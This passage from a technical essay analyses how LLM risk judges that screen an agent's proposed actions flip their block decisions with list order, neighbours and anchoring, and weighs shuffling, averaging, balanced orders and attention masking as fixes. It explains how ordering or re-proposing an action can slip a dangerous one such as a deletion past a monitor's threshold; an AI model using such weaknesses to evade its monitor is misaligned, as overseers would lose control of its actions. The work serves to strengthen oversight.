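The shared goal can also make actions harder to tell apart. An agent asked to free up disk space may propose four ways of deleting the same folder, differing only in whether they keep a copy or include hidden files. All four could score close to the threshold. If listing near-copies together makes their scores more similar, as it did with refund decisions, one unusually low score could lower the others and let all four through.

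One extreme action in a list creates the opposite problem, because contrast would make later actions look safer. The same would happen in a list of comments only if it contained something equally extreme. Agents may rarely propose such actions, but the judge's other scores matter most when they do.

Some evidence contradicts another assumption of the simple model above, that a list moves every score by a similar small amount. Small models flipped 6–21% of their decisions even on comments and answers that they were sure about when rating them alone. An action could therefore score well above the threshold when rated alone and still fall below it in a particular list.

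Uncertainty may grow with the number of options too. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Gemma 4 12B gave its top answer a probability below 90% on 7% of questions with two options and on 29% with 20. Qwen3-8B was unsure at a similar rate, but when it was unsure, shuffling the options changed more of its answers. The number of borderline cases is therefore not enough to predict a model's flip rate. This evidence is weaker for risk scores than for choices, because each added option is another possible answer to a question that allows only one, while any number of actions in a list can be dangerous.

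Judgments of actions will probably flip less often overall than judgments of comments and student answers, because many actions are plainly harmless. A lower flip rate would not make decisions to block an action reliable, however. In the customer-service experiment, the judges that approved nearly everything were the most stable overall, but most of their few refusals still depended on order.

### The missing experiment

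An experiment with 1,000 actions could settle much of this. An agent would propose eight alternative next actions for each of 125 situations. Each situation would include a user's request, a record of what the agent has done and the relevant facts about the system. Runs like those of Tang and colleagues could supply some of the situations, but the set would also need many harmless actions.

The experimenter would split the eight actions in each situation into two lists of four. A judge would score the actions from 0 to 10, with a threshold set beforehand on other actions. Three people would also score each action without seeing the others, so the experimenter could tell whether a change in the judge's score was an improvement.

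Four orders are enough to balance a list of four actions. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each action appears once in every slot and once directly after each of the others. Ratings from these orders would show the average effect of each slot, and whether an action scores lower directly after a dangerous action than after a harmless one.

| Condition | What it measures | Prompts per model |
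|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | score without neighbours | 1,000 |
| Alone, same prompt again | random variation | 1,000 |
| Alone, instructions reworded | effect of trivial changes | 1,000 |
| Lists of four, in four orders | slot and order | 1,000 |
| Same lists, same prompt again | random variation in lists | 250 |
| Same lists, instructions reworded | effect of trivial changes in lists | 250 |
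| New lists from the same eight actions, in four orders | membership | 1,000 |
| Alone, with a sample score of 2 or 8 | anchoring | 2,000 |
| Lists, with a sample score of 2 or 8 | anchoring in lists | 500 |
| After one scripted action and score | contrast and assimilation | 4,000 |

This comes to 12,000 prompts per model. Each new list should contain only actions from the same situation, because an action from another situation would involve a different goal and system. The description must also include every fact that could be learned from a neighbouring action, so that no change in score is justified.

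The sample scores would appear only in an example of the answer format, and the other conditions would show the format without a number. The prompts with sample scores of 2 and 8 would differ only in that number.

The experiment in the last row varies an earlier action and its score independently to measure the effect of each. Before each of the 1,000 actions, the judge would see either a harmless or an extreme action for the same situation, with a score of either 2 or 9 already written. Two of the four combinations are implausible, such as a score of 2 for erasing a server, and could make the judge less certain, so the experimenter should report all four results, not just two averages. If a provider does not let users write the start of a model's answer, the scripted score could appear in an earlier turn of the conversation.

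The main result would be the flip rate between two orders or two lists, minus the flip rate when the instructions are reworded but the layout stays the same. The experimenter should also report the average change in score and the share of blocked actions that stay blocked, because the flip rate alone cannot show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient.

### How many actions are enough?

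If a fraction *p* of *n* independent decisions flip, the standard error of the measured flip rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 actions and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about 8.1% to 11.9%.

Decisions in the same list are not independent, because one unusual score can shift several others and the eight actions in a situation share its facts. If *m* actions share a situation and their flips have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With eight actions and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is √1.7 ≈ 1.3. This raises the standard error to 1.24 points, the same as with 588 independent actions. Using more situations with fewer actions each would reduce this loss of precision. The analysis should resample whole situations to account for both kinds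 of dependence.

The comparison with rewording needs more precision, since both flip rates are uncertain. If reordering flips 10% of decisions and rewording flips 4%, the standard error of the six-point difference is

1.3 × √((0.1 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. The experiment would almost certainly detect a difference of that size, and would detect one of about four points roughly 80% of the time. This treats the two kinds of flip as independent. Borderline actions probably flip under both changes, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

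A random sample of 1,000 actions could include too few of the cases that matter most to give precise estimates for them. If only 100 were close to the threshold and 27% of those flipped, the standard error for that group would be 4.4 points before allowing for clustering. If the judge blocked 50 actions but no longer blocked 40% of them in another list, the standard error would be 6.9 points. The experimenter should therefore include extra borderline and dangerous actions, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in real use. They should use people's scores or a separate pilot run to decide which actions are borderline. Scores from the main test would select some actions because of the same random shifts that the experiment is meant to measure.

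## How much do shuffling and averaging fix?

If a judge's scores depend on the order of the list, a system can shuffle the actions once before the judge rates them. It can also have the judge rate them in several orders, then average each action's scores or take a majority vote on whether to block it. Or it can put each action into several new lists, so that its neighbours change too.

| Procedure | What it removes | What remains |
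|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | a lasting advantage for actions that always appear in the same place | each decision still depends on a chance order |
| Average or vote over several orders of one list | much of the effect of slot and order | the effect of which actions share the list |
| Average or vote over several new lists | much of the effect of slot, order and neighbours | any consistent difference between rating in lists and rating alone |

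### A single shuffle

Suppose a judge rates five actions, and an action's position in the list shifts its score by +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, from first to last. An action that deserves a 6.5 then scores 7.5, 7.0, 6.5, 6.0 or 5.5, depending on its position. If the system blocks actions that score 6 or higher, it blocks this one in every position except the last.

An agent that always lists deletions last would get them rated a point too low at every step. Random shuffling prevents this, because over many lists every kind of action appears equally often in every slot and the shifts average to zero. It also stops anyone from arranging a list to get a particular action approved.

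Shuffling doesn't improve individual decisions, though. The action above now has a 20% chance of going ahead, and two shuffles lead to different decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the agent can propose the action again and the system reshuffles each time, the chance that it is approved at least once in three attempts rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Storing the first verdict and applying it to repeated proposals would keep the chance at 20%.

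A single shuffle can make ratings worse if the original order was informative. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They measured how well the grades separated relevant from irrelevant passages by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. When the models graded 30 passages in a single call, shuffling lowered this measure in six of nine combinations of model and dataset and raised it in two. When the researchers averaged grades over 15 calls, shuffling before each call beat keeping the original order in eight combinations and tied in the ninth.

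The search engine had probably put the most promising passages first, and two of the models tended to give higher scores to passages in that position, so their bias happened to help. The order of an agent's list may reflect which action it prefers, but that is weak evidence of which action is most harmful, so shuffling removes less useful information for a risk judge.

### From swapped pairs to repeated lists

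Averaging over orders began as a fix for comparisons between two answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score two chatbot answers to each of 80 questions, with both answers in one prompt. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46% of the questions and ChatGPT's on 83%, although the prompt told the models to ignore order. To correct for this, the researchers scored each pair in both orders and averaged each answer's scores.

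They also tested whether swapping the order helps more than repeating the ratings in one order. Six ratings in one order matched the majority verdict of three people 60.9% of the time for GPT-4, while three ratings in each order, at the same cost, matched it 62.5% of the time. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Swapping did better for both models, but GPT-4's gain was little more than one question out of 80.

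Longer lists have many possible orders, so later work sampled them at random. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, had a model rank the same list in several shuffled orders and computed the ranking closest to all the results. The method produces no scores, so it can't be used with a threshold.

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same list of items in several orders and took a majority vote on each item. They tested this on 320 yes-or-no reading questions, among other tasks. With 32 questions per prompt, GPT-4 answered 87.8% correctly in one order and 90.9% with a vote over nine orders, compared with 90.6% when it answered each question alone. GPT-3.5 rose from 70.0% to 77.8% with voting, compared with 86.8% when it answered each question alone. Voting recovered all the accuracy that GPT-4 lost when questions were listed together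 but only part of what GPT-3.5 lost, because voting can't correct an answer that the model gets wrong in most orders.

Korikov and colleagues averaged scores instead of votes and called the method batched self-consistency. On a set of legal searches, 15 calls raised GPT-4o's ranking quality from 43.8% to 51.3% when it graded passages in lists. When GPT-4o graded them one at a time, the same number of calls raised ranking quality only from 44.9% to 46.8%, and the process took 15.3 times as long. Averaged list ratings can therefore be better than averaged single-item ratings on tasks where seeing the other items helps.

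### How rotations can fail

The simplest way to balance the slots is to rotate the list. A list of five actions has five rotations, and across them each action appears once in every slot. In the example above, the five scores of 7.5, 7.0, 6.5, 6.0 and 5.5 average 6.5, so the slot effects cancel exactly.

Rotations, however, barely change which actions are adjacent. In the file-server order A, B, E, C, D, the most dangerous action, E (delete all snapshots), comes just before C (delete "old_builds"). Suppose C should be rated 6.5, but a contrast effect lowers its rating by one point whenever it comes directly after E.

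| Rotation | C's slot | Directly after E? | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, C, D | 4 | yes | 5.0 |
| B, E, C, D, A | 3 | yes | 5.5 |
| E, C, D, A, B | 2 | yes | 6.0 |
| C, D, A, B, E | 1 | no | 7.5 |
| D, A, B, E, C | 5 | yes | 4.5 |

C follows E in four of the five rotations. Its average score is 5.7, below the cutoff of 6, so the system allows it. A majority vote also allows C, because only two of the five scores reach 6.

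In a random order, C comes directly after E one time in five, so its average rating over many random orders is 6.5 − 0.2 = 6.3 and the system blocks it. Five random orders may still give the wrong result by chance. In this example, their average falls below 6 about 19% of the time, and a majority vote lets C through about 16% of the time.

If the list is shuffled once and then rotated, C gets through 25% of the time, more often than with five independent shuffles. The rotations cancel the slot effects perfectly but repeat the same neighbour effect. In a quarter of shuffles, E comes just before C, or E is last and C first, and C's ratings average 5.7 over the five rotations. In the other shuffles, they average 6.5.

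### Orders that balance the neighbours

Statisticians solved a similar problem for experiments that give each subject several treatments in succession, where one treatment may still be acting when the next begins. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) shows how to choose a set of orders in which every treatment directly follows every other one equally often. This takes *n* orders if the number of treatments *n* is even, and 2*n* if it is odd.

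Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page of course notes, compares two sets of four orders:

| Rotations | Balanced orders |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B C D |
| B C D A | B D A C |
| C D A B | C A D B |
| D A B C | D C B A |

In both sets, every letter appears once in each slot. In the rotations, B comes directly after A three times and never directly after C or D. In the balanced orders, B comes directly after each of the other letters once.

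For an even number of items, numbered from 0, such a set can start with the zigzag 0, 1, *n* − 1, 2, *n* − 2 and so on. For four items this is 0, 1, 3, 2. Adding 1 to every number gives the next order, with 4 wrapping round to 0. The steps in the first order are +1, +2 and −1, which is the same as +3 after wrapping. Each possible step occurs exactly once, so across the four orders each item directly follows every other item exactly once.

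With five items, the zigzag is 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, and its steps are +1, +3, +3 and +1. The steps +2 and +4 appear only when the order is read backwards, so an odd number of items needs twice as many orders. For the file-server actions, the ten orders are ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB, EADBC and their reverses. C comes directly after E in two of the ten and appears twice in every slot, so its average is exactly 6.3, with no chance involved.

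C's balanced average is still not the 6.5 it should be, because balancing spreads the neighbour effect evenly across the actions other than E without removing it. Each of those four actions follows E in two of the ten orders, which lowers its average by 0.2 points. E's average is not lowered, because E never follows itself.

These designs also balance only the item directly before each action. Penn State's notes justify this with a poor assumption for language models, namely that effects from further back are usually negligible if the immediate ones are. In Li and Ding's experiment, for example, Claude's verdicts depended on the previous three. Williams also describes designs that balance any number of preceding items when *n* is a prime or a power of a prime. They need *n*(*n* − 1) orders (20 for five actions, 56 for eight) and don't account for any effect that depends on a particular combination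 of earlier items.

### The part that more orders cannot remove

Averaging over orders works only on what changes between orders. Xie and Alanwar express this as a formula for the variance that a random list adds to an item's average score over *m* random orders:

variance = M + O/m

M is the part that comes from membership, and O is the part that comes from the item's slot and the order of its neighbours, including any interaction between slot and membership. As the number of orders, m, increases, O/m shrinks towards zero while M stays the same.

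Suppose lists contribute 10% of the variance in a judge's scores. In Xie and Alanwar's voting experiment, membership accounted for 17% of the lists' contribution on average, so M would be 1.7% and O would be 8.3%. Averaging over nine orders reduces the lists' contribution to 1.7% + 8.3%/9 = 2.6%. With a threshold at the median, the flip rate between two random lists falls from 14.4% to 7.6%. Averaging over more orders could lower it further, but not below 6.1%.

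Drawing new lists each time changes the formula to (M + O)/m, because the neighbours differ in every list. With more lists, the result approaches the item's average over all possible lists, which may still differ from the score the judge gives the item alone.

A judge often rates all of an agent's proposed actions together, so shuffling changes only their order. If one of five actions is catastrophic and makes the other four look safer in every order, averaging the ratings won't remove the error. Splitting eight candidates into different groups of four would vary which actions are rated together, but only among the agent's own proposals.

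### Does repetition work as well as reordering?

Averaging several ratings can improve scores even if order has no effect, because averages of whole-number grades are finer and produce fewer ties. A fair test of shuffling therefore has to compare it with averaging the same number of ratings in a single order.

Xu and colleagues made this comparison by reordering the descriptions of a rating scale's five levels, rather than a list of items. They measured how well the judges' average scores correlated with human ratings of stories and summaries. The table shows how much of the improvement from ten balanced orders each method achieved with less computation.

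| Ratings averaged | Share of the ten-order gain |
|---|---|
| One order, once | 0% |
| One order, ten times | 8% |
| Three different orders | 70% |
| Five different orders | 87% |
| Ten different orders | 100% |

Repetition achieved almost nothing because the judges ran at a temperature of 0, where they give nearly the same answer every time. Korikov and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that repetition could help a great deal. They divided 30 legal passages into three lists of ten and averaged the results of 15 calls. GPT-4o's score on the precision-recall measure rose from 31 to 44 when the original order was repeated, and to 46 when the passages were reshuffled into new lists each time. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 22 to 27 with repetition and to 38 with reshuffling. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from repetition, while most of Sonnet's came from changing the lists.

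In Xu and colleagues' experiment, exactly balanced orders worked about as well as random ones. Their correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.015 when ten orders of each kind were used, and the difference was statistically clear in only two of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Ten balanced orders clearly beat ten repetitions of a fixed order in eight combinations, by up to 0.083, mostly for judges with a strong position bias. Results were similar when the researchers reordered the criteria instead of the levels. Balanced orders clearly beat a fixed order in six of 12 combinations and were always within 0.02 of random ones.

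Balancing neighbours may still be useful despite this result. The balanced orders were all rotations of the normal or reversed scale, so level 3 always came first or directly after level 2 or level 4. Averaging over ten random orders also already cuts the variance from slots to a tenth, which leaves little for exact balance to improve. Designs like those of Williams might help more with only four orders, but none of these experiments used them.

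### How many flips survive a vote?

Xie and Alanwar tested majority voting on lists of items. For two of their random divisions of the comments and student answers into lists, they had the five smaller models rate every list in nine orders. They then compared each item's majority decision in the first division with its majority decision in the second. The table shows the flip rate for four of the ten model-task combinations, including the lowest and the highest.

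| Model and task | One order | Three orders | Five orders | Nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, grading | 11.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, harm | 13.3% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, harm | 18.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, grading | 21.9% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 12.4% |

Across all ten combinations, using three orders left 71–76% of the flips, five left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. Adding more orders would reduce the flips only slowly. In Xie and Alanwar's fitted model, 4.5–8.9% of all items would still flip however many orders were used.

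Membership is one reason for the slow progress. The model predicts that if membership had no effect, a vote over nine orders would leave only 42–45% of the flips. Voting also slows progress because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. For example, a majority vote puts scores of 5.9, 5.9 and 9 below a threshold of 6, although their average is 6.9. Under the same assumption about membership, averaging the scores over nine orders would leave 34–37% of the flips. In the data, where membership does have an effect, averaging the models' probabilities left 49–60%, hardly better than voting.

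Changing the other items in the list helps a little more than reordering the same list, for the same amount of computation. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, two votes that each combined three different lists disagreed on 9.7% of the items, averaged over the ten combinations. Two votes that each combined three orders of one list disagreed on 10.7%. The figures come from separate runs on different hardware, so the gap is only approximate.

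Korikov and colleagues found a similar small advantage for relevance grades when they drew new lists each time instead of reshuffling fixed lists. With 15 calls, new lists did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, equally well in five and worse in one. The average gain was about one point on the precision-recall measure. But the fixed lists grouped passages by their original search rank, so new lists may have helped because they mixed strong and weak passages.

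### Fifteen lists against one item alone

Xie and Alanwar also placed every item in 15 different lists and compared the majority decision with the model's decision when it judged the item alone. The two still disagreed on 8.4–17.8% of items. Using 15 lists instead of one reduced the average disagreement only from 16.0% to 12.6%.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from a general change in strictness. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold for lists so that list rating and single-item rating flagged the same number of items, and the average disagreement fell to 10.4%. The adjustment removed about half of the disagreement for Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harmful comments. In most other combinations of model and task, the models rated particular items differently in lists, and changing the threshold for all items could not correct that.

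An earlier test by the same researchers gave a similar result for borderline cases. They placed 144 ambiguous Chinese comments in lists of 16 and averaged each comment's ratings across six lists, which covered three positions and two sets of neighbours. For four of the models, 10–24% of the decisions still differed from those the models made when rating each comment alone.

These disagreements are not necessarily errors. With the adjusted threshold, the single-item decision differed from the majority of 13 lists on 10.4% of items, and the decision from one further list differed from such a majority on 11.0%. Rating an item alone therefore agrees with the majority about as often as rating it in one more list. Where the single-item decision and the majority of 15 lists disagreed, the human label matched the majority more than half the time in four of the ten combinations, with a high of 83%.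 Averaging over lists makes a judge more consistent, but neither the average nor the single-item score is necessarily right.

### Why the reported benefits differ

Frohmann and colleagues reported a larger benefit. When they averaged Qwen3-4B's relevance scores over ten shuffles, the overlap between the sets of passages that passed the threshold rose from 0.439 to 0.707, matching GPT-5.4's overlap with one shuffle.

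Converting overlap into the share of passages that change makes it easier to compare with flips. If two sets have the same size and an overlap of J, the share of each set that is missing from the other is (1 − J)/(1 + J). By this estimate, another shuffle would drop about 39% of the kept passages without averaging and about 17% with it, so about 44% of the changes remain. The conversion is rough because the overlaps are averages over 18 collections and the sets vary in size.

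Averaging over three orders can recover 70% of a gain in one study and leave over 70% of the flips in another, partly because the two measures respond differently to the same reduction in noise. Suppose an item's score varies slightly, and only with order. Averaging it over *m* random orders reduces the variance to 1/*m* of its original value. The loss of correlation with human ratings falls in proportion to the variance, but flips fall only in proportion to its square root.

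| Orders averaged | Variance left | Share of the ten-order gain in correlation | Flips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 74% | 58% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 32% |

Xu and colleagues' figures of 70% and 87% are close to those in the third column. Both are percentages of the improvement achieved with ten orders, not of the total error in the scores, so 87% does not mean that 13% of the bias remains.

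Xie and Alanwar's figures are higher than those in the last column because their lists kept the same members and they took votes instead of averages. Frohmann and colleagues averaged scores and reshuffled all 100 passages each time, which changed each passage's neighbours as well as the order. That probably explains why their result is closer to the simple prediction.

The remaining instability also depends on how a system uses the scores. A second model's answer changed 22% of the time without averaging and 16% of the time with the same ten-shuffle averages. When the scores selected the best and worst of several responses, the selected pair changed 88% of the time without averaging and still changed 64% of the time with it. Running whichever candidate has the lowest risk score would resemble this second use more than applying a threshold does, because a tiny difference between two scores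 can decide the choice.

The flip rate is the relevant measure for blocking decisions, and a gain in correlation is a poor guide to it. Judging from these studies, averaging over three to five orders would still leave about half to three-quarters of the flips in a list of ambiguous actions. This estimate is extrapolated from results on comments, answers and passages, nearly all of them from small models.

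### When extra orders cost more than separate prompts

Each extra order means another full prompt. With the same token counts as in the earlier example (1,000 for the instructions and 100 per action), the input costs compare as follows, before any discount for stored instructions:

| Actions | Each action alone | One list | Most orders that cost less than rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 1,500 | 3 |
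| 8 | 8,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 25 | 27,500 | 3,500 | 7 |

The ten balanced orders for five actions would take 15,000 tokens, nearly three times as many as rating each action alone. Averaging therefore uses tokens most efficiently on long lists, but position effects in long lists can also be the hardest to fix. When Korikov and colleagues put 90 passages in one prompt, the models could barely tell relevant from irrelevant passages near the end, and averaging cannot recover a distinction that the model fails to make in many of the positions. On the legal searches, GPT-4o scored 29 on the precision-recall measure after 15 shuffled calls with all 90 passages, compared with 36 when they divided the passages into new lists of 30.

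Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the number of model calls by stopping early. Their models added "confident" or "not confident" to each answer, and they stopped querying an item once it had received the same confident answer twice in a row. About 80% of items finished within two rounds. For risk scores, stopping this early could settle many borderline actions by chance. If an action is blocked in half of all orders, two random orders agree half the time, and Xie and Alanwar found that models are often confident in decisions that they reverse when given a new list.

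Disagreement between orders is more useful as a reason to ask a person. Wang and colleagues collected six verdicts on each pair of answers, three in each order, and sent the 20% of questions with the most varied verdicts to human annotators. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. The annotators' majority verdict was also the standard for accuracy, so every question sent to them counted as correct. Sending a random 20% would have raised accuracy by about 7.5 points, since GPT-4 was wrong on 37.5% of all questions. The actual gain of 11.3 points shows that varied verdicts helped identify the errors, although only 16 questions were sent to annotators.

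Agreement between a few orders is weak evidence that a decision is stable. An action that the judge blocks in 80% of orders gets the same decision in all three of three random orders 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Sending actions to a person only when the decisions disagree would therefore miss about half of such actions. Nearly all of those missed would be blocked, but about 1 in 65 would go ahead because the judge allowed them in all three orders.

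## What works besides averaging?

Averaging over orders requires rating each action several times and still leaves many flips. The alternatives are to change the prompt, rate each action alone, restrict which parts of the prompt the model can attend to, or train the model to give each action the same score regardless of order.

### Changing the prompt

Xu and colleagues compared six prompts in their experiment on the order of a scale's levels. To separate position from meaning, they fitted a model in which the appeal of each level is a sum of three parts:

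appeal = fit between level and text + general leniency or strictness + α

Here α is a bonus for the level's position in the list. The standard deviation of α across the five positions measures the strength of the bias, and it was 0.377 with the standard prompt. If two levels fit a text equally well and one has a bonus larger by that amount, the judge is e^0.377 = 1.46 times as likely to pick it as the other.

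| Prompt | Spread of α | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list of levels | 0.377 | 1.00 |
| Levels described in running prose | 0.455 | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.373 | 0.99 |
| Second rating after seeing the first | 0.356 | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.347 | 0.92 |
| Two worked reference points | 0.249 | 0.66 |

The bias stayed statistically clear in at least 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset under every prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Replacing the list with prose made the bias stronger, so the list format is not its cause.

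Only the reference points, one worked example for each end of the scale, helped much. They cut the spread by a third, which lowers the factor of 1.46 to 1.28. A risk prompt could use a harmless action and a catastrophic one as its examples, but their scores could act as anchors. Xu and colleagues measured the preference for positions and did not measure whether the examples moved the average score. They reordered the levels of a scale, so the result may not hold when the actions in a list are reordered.

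Rewording the prompt has worked no better for lists of items. Frohmann and colleagues told the model to "evaluate every document independently", yet reshuffling the documents gave Qwen3-4B an overlap of only 0.439. In their earlier tests on Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar removed the phrase "read in context" from the question and, separately, quoted the target comment inside it, but the effect of the list remained both times.

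Distributing items differently among prompts can improve a ranking without stabilising decisions. Frohmann and colleagues normally put the top 20 search results in the first prompt, the next 20 in the second and so on. When they assigned results to each prompt in turn, so that every prompt held a mixture of higher- and lower-ranked results, Qwen3-4B's nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 to 0.422. This measure of ranking quality runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant items near the top. The overlap between the sets that passed the threshold rose only from 0.439 to 0.443.

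Correcting the scores afterwards has the same weakness. CapCal, a calibration method that adjusts the model's probabilities without regard to the items' content, left the overlap at 0.427. This kind of correction can subtract a fixed bonus for an item's position, but it can't undo the influence of particular neighbouring items, which causes most of the flips.

Two changes to the surrounding program do matter. The first is to put a fixed placeholder in every score slot, as Frohmann and colleagues did, which keeps earlier ratings from influencing later ones. The choice of placeholder affected ranking quality, which was 0.369 with 0, 0.354 with 1, 0.341 with 2 and only 0.201 with 3, the top grade.

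The rule for breaking ties also matters when a system picks the candidate with the lowest risk score. GPT-5.4 gave both passages the same score in nearly half of all pairs. When Frohmann and colleagues broke ties by list order, reordering changed the second model's answer in 20% of comparisons and the selected pair of responses in 85%. A rule that ignored list order reduced these figures to 9% and 49% with the same model and prompt.

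### Rating each action alone

Rating one action per prompt removes all list effects because there is no list, but it leaves the effects of sample scores, of the order of the levels and criteria, and of the order of the evidence about the action.

Single-item ratings also depend somewhat on wording. Xie and Alanwar found that rewording the instruction changed 3.1–8.3% of the five smaller models' single-item decisions on harm and grading, and renaming the item's label changed 0.8–3.0%. Both ranges are below the 11–22% that changed when they put the items in new lists.

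The usual objection is cost, since each prompt repeats the instructions. Providers reduce this cost with a prompt cache, which stores the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Let *S* be the number of shared tokens, *L* the tokens per action, *k* the number of actions in a list and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. A prompt with one action needs the shared text once per action, and a list needs it once per *k* actions. This gives the input cost per action, in tokens at the normal price:

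| Layout | Formula | Compared with lists of 20 | Compared with lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | S + L | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Alone, cached instructions | cS + L | 300 | 300 |
| List, no cache | S/k + L | 200 | 350 |
| List, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 110 | 125 |

The figures are based on 2,000 shared tokens, 100 tokens per action, and cached tokens priced at one tenth of the normal rate. Rating each action alone with a cache costs the equivalent of 100 more full-price tokens per action than rating 20 actions in an uncached list, and 190 more than rating them in a cached list.

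Subtracting the third formula from the second gives (c − 1/k)S. Rating alone with a cache is therefore cheaper than an uncached list whenever *c* is below 1/*k*. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, this means lists of fewer than ten actions, such as those from an agent that proposes four or eight candidates. Rating alone always costs more than rating a cached list once, by c(1 − 1/k)S per action, but averaging over several orders can cost more than that difference. Three cached orders of a list of 20 cost 330 tokens per action, compared with 300 for rating each action alone.

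The calculation leaves out the cost of the output and the one-time cost of writing the cache. It also holds only if the prompt puts all shared text before the action. Xie and Alanwar report that cached text costs at most a tenth of the normal price on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 on, but that an opening must be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long to be cached, depending on the model. Short instructions may not qualify. On a developer's own hardware, reusing the opening takes almost no compute, so *c* is close to zero and the two layouts take about the same compute.

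A long record of the agent's work makes rating each action alone much more expensive than rating the actions in a list. Suppose the judge needs 20,000 tokens of conversation to understand eight candidate actions. With caching, rating each action alone costs the equivalent of 2,100 tokens per action, six times the 350 for a list. A designer could shorten the record, but that might remove the fact that makes an action dangerous.

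Separate prompts may also take longer. In tests by Frohmann and colleagues, scoring 20 passages per prompt took 45% less time per query than scoring them one at a time. A system that moves from lists to single items also needs a new threshold, because the same model can become much stricter or more lenient when the layout changes.

### Restricting attention

Rating alone keeps actions apart by putting them in different prompts. A change inside the model can do the same within one prompt.

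Order can affect a transformer only through its position encoding and its attention mask, the table that determines which tokens each token may attend to. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both. Their method, set-based prompting, works on a finished model without training:

1. The instructions keep their normal positions, such as 1 to 2,000.
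2. Every action starts at position 2,001, wherever it stands in the prompt.
3. The mask lets each action attend to the instructions and to itself, but to no other action.
4. Text after the actions continues from the end of the longest one and attends to everything before it.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the output is then the same for every order of the actions. The proof doesn't make the scores separable, because of the last step. If the judge writes its scores after all the actions, each score can draw on all of them. In the earlier notation, the score in slot *t* has the probability

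p(yₜ | u, {x₁, …, xₖ}, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the braces mark a set with no order. Replacing two neighbours can still change the result, and so can the scores already written. The judge must also indicate which score belongs to which action. Numbering the actions would solve that, but the numbers themselves state an order, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The remaining step is to compute each score before information from different actions mixes. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) does this in InvariRank, a system that ranks films and books for a user. InvariRank uses the same kind of mask and the same shared positions, but it scores each item by the average log-probability of that item's own tokens given the user's history. Each score then depends only on the shared text u and one item xᵢ, so sᵢ = g(u, xᵢ), as in single-item rating.

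| Part of the prompt | Ordinary model attends to | Set-based prompting | InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action B, after A | instructions, A, B | instructions, B | instructions, B |
| Score of B | instructions, all actions, earlier scores | instructions, all actions, earlier scores | instructions, B |

A risk judge would need a score slot directly after each action, inside the masked block, because the log-probability of an action's text does not measure harm. According to Xie and Alanwar, for this to make ratings separable, each score must depend only on the shared instructions and its own action, and the action's label and position numbers must not depend on its place in the list.

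To test InvariRank, Bito and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to rank lists of 25 films, once with the restrictions and once with ordinary attention, using the same training objective and scoring method. They compared the rankings from different input orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 when they agree on half. InvariRank scored 0.988 and the ordinary model scored 0.886. A list of 25 has 300 pairs, so reordering the input reversed about two pairs with InvariRank and 17 without it. The two reversals with InvariRank probably come from rounding in the computation, because the design prevents input order from affecting the ranking in any other way.

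Most of the improvement came from the mask, which alone gave a tau of 0.919. Shared positions alone gave 0.539, no better than the untrained model.

Ranking quality fell from 0.849 to 0.817 on films and from 0.411 to 0.387 on books, probably because the model can no longer compare candidates, which Bito and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The training objective still compares the candidates' scores, but the model processes each item without using information from the others.

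Set-based prompting has a different drawback. Text after the set attends to several tokens with the same position number, which never happens in ordinary training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with older models from the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families. On a common-sense test, accuracy was within the range of scores from two ordinary orders for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. On a broader knowledge test, where they tried all 24 orders of four options, the Llama 2 models did at least as well with set-based prompting as with a typical order, but Llama 3 did about as badly as with its worst order.

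Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, recovered the lost accuracy by training Llama-2-7B on prompts in the new format. The choice of training objective was decisive. With the usual objective, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, accuracy fell. They succeeded with

loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

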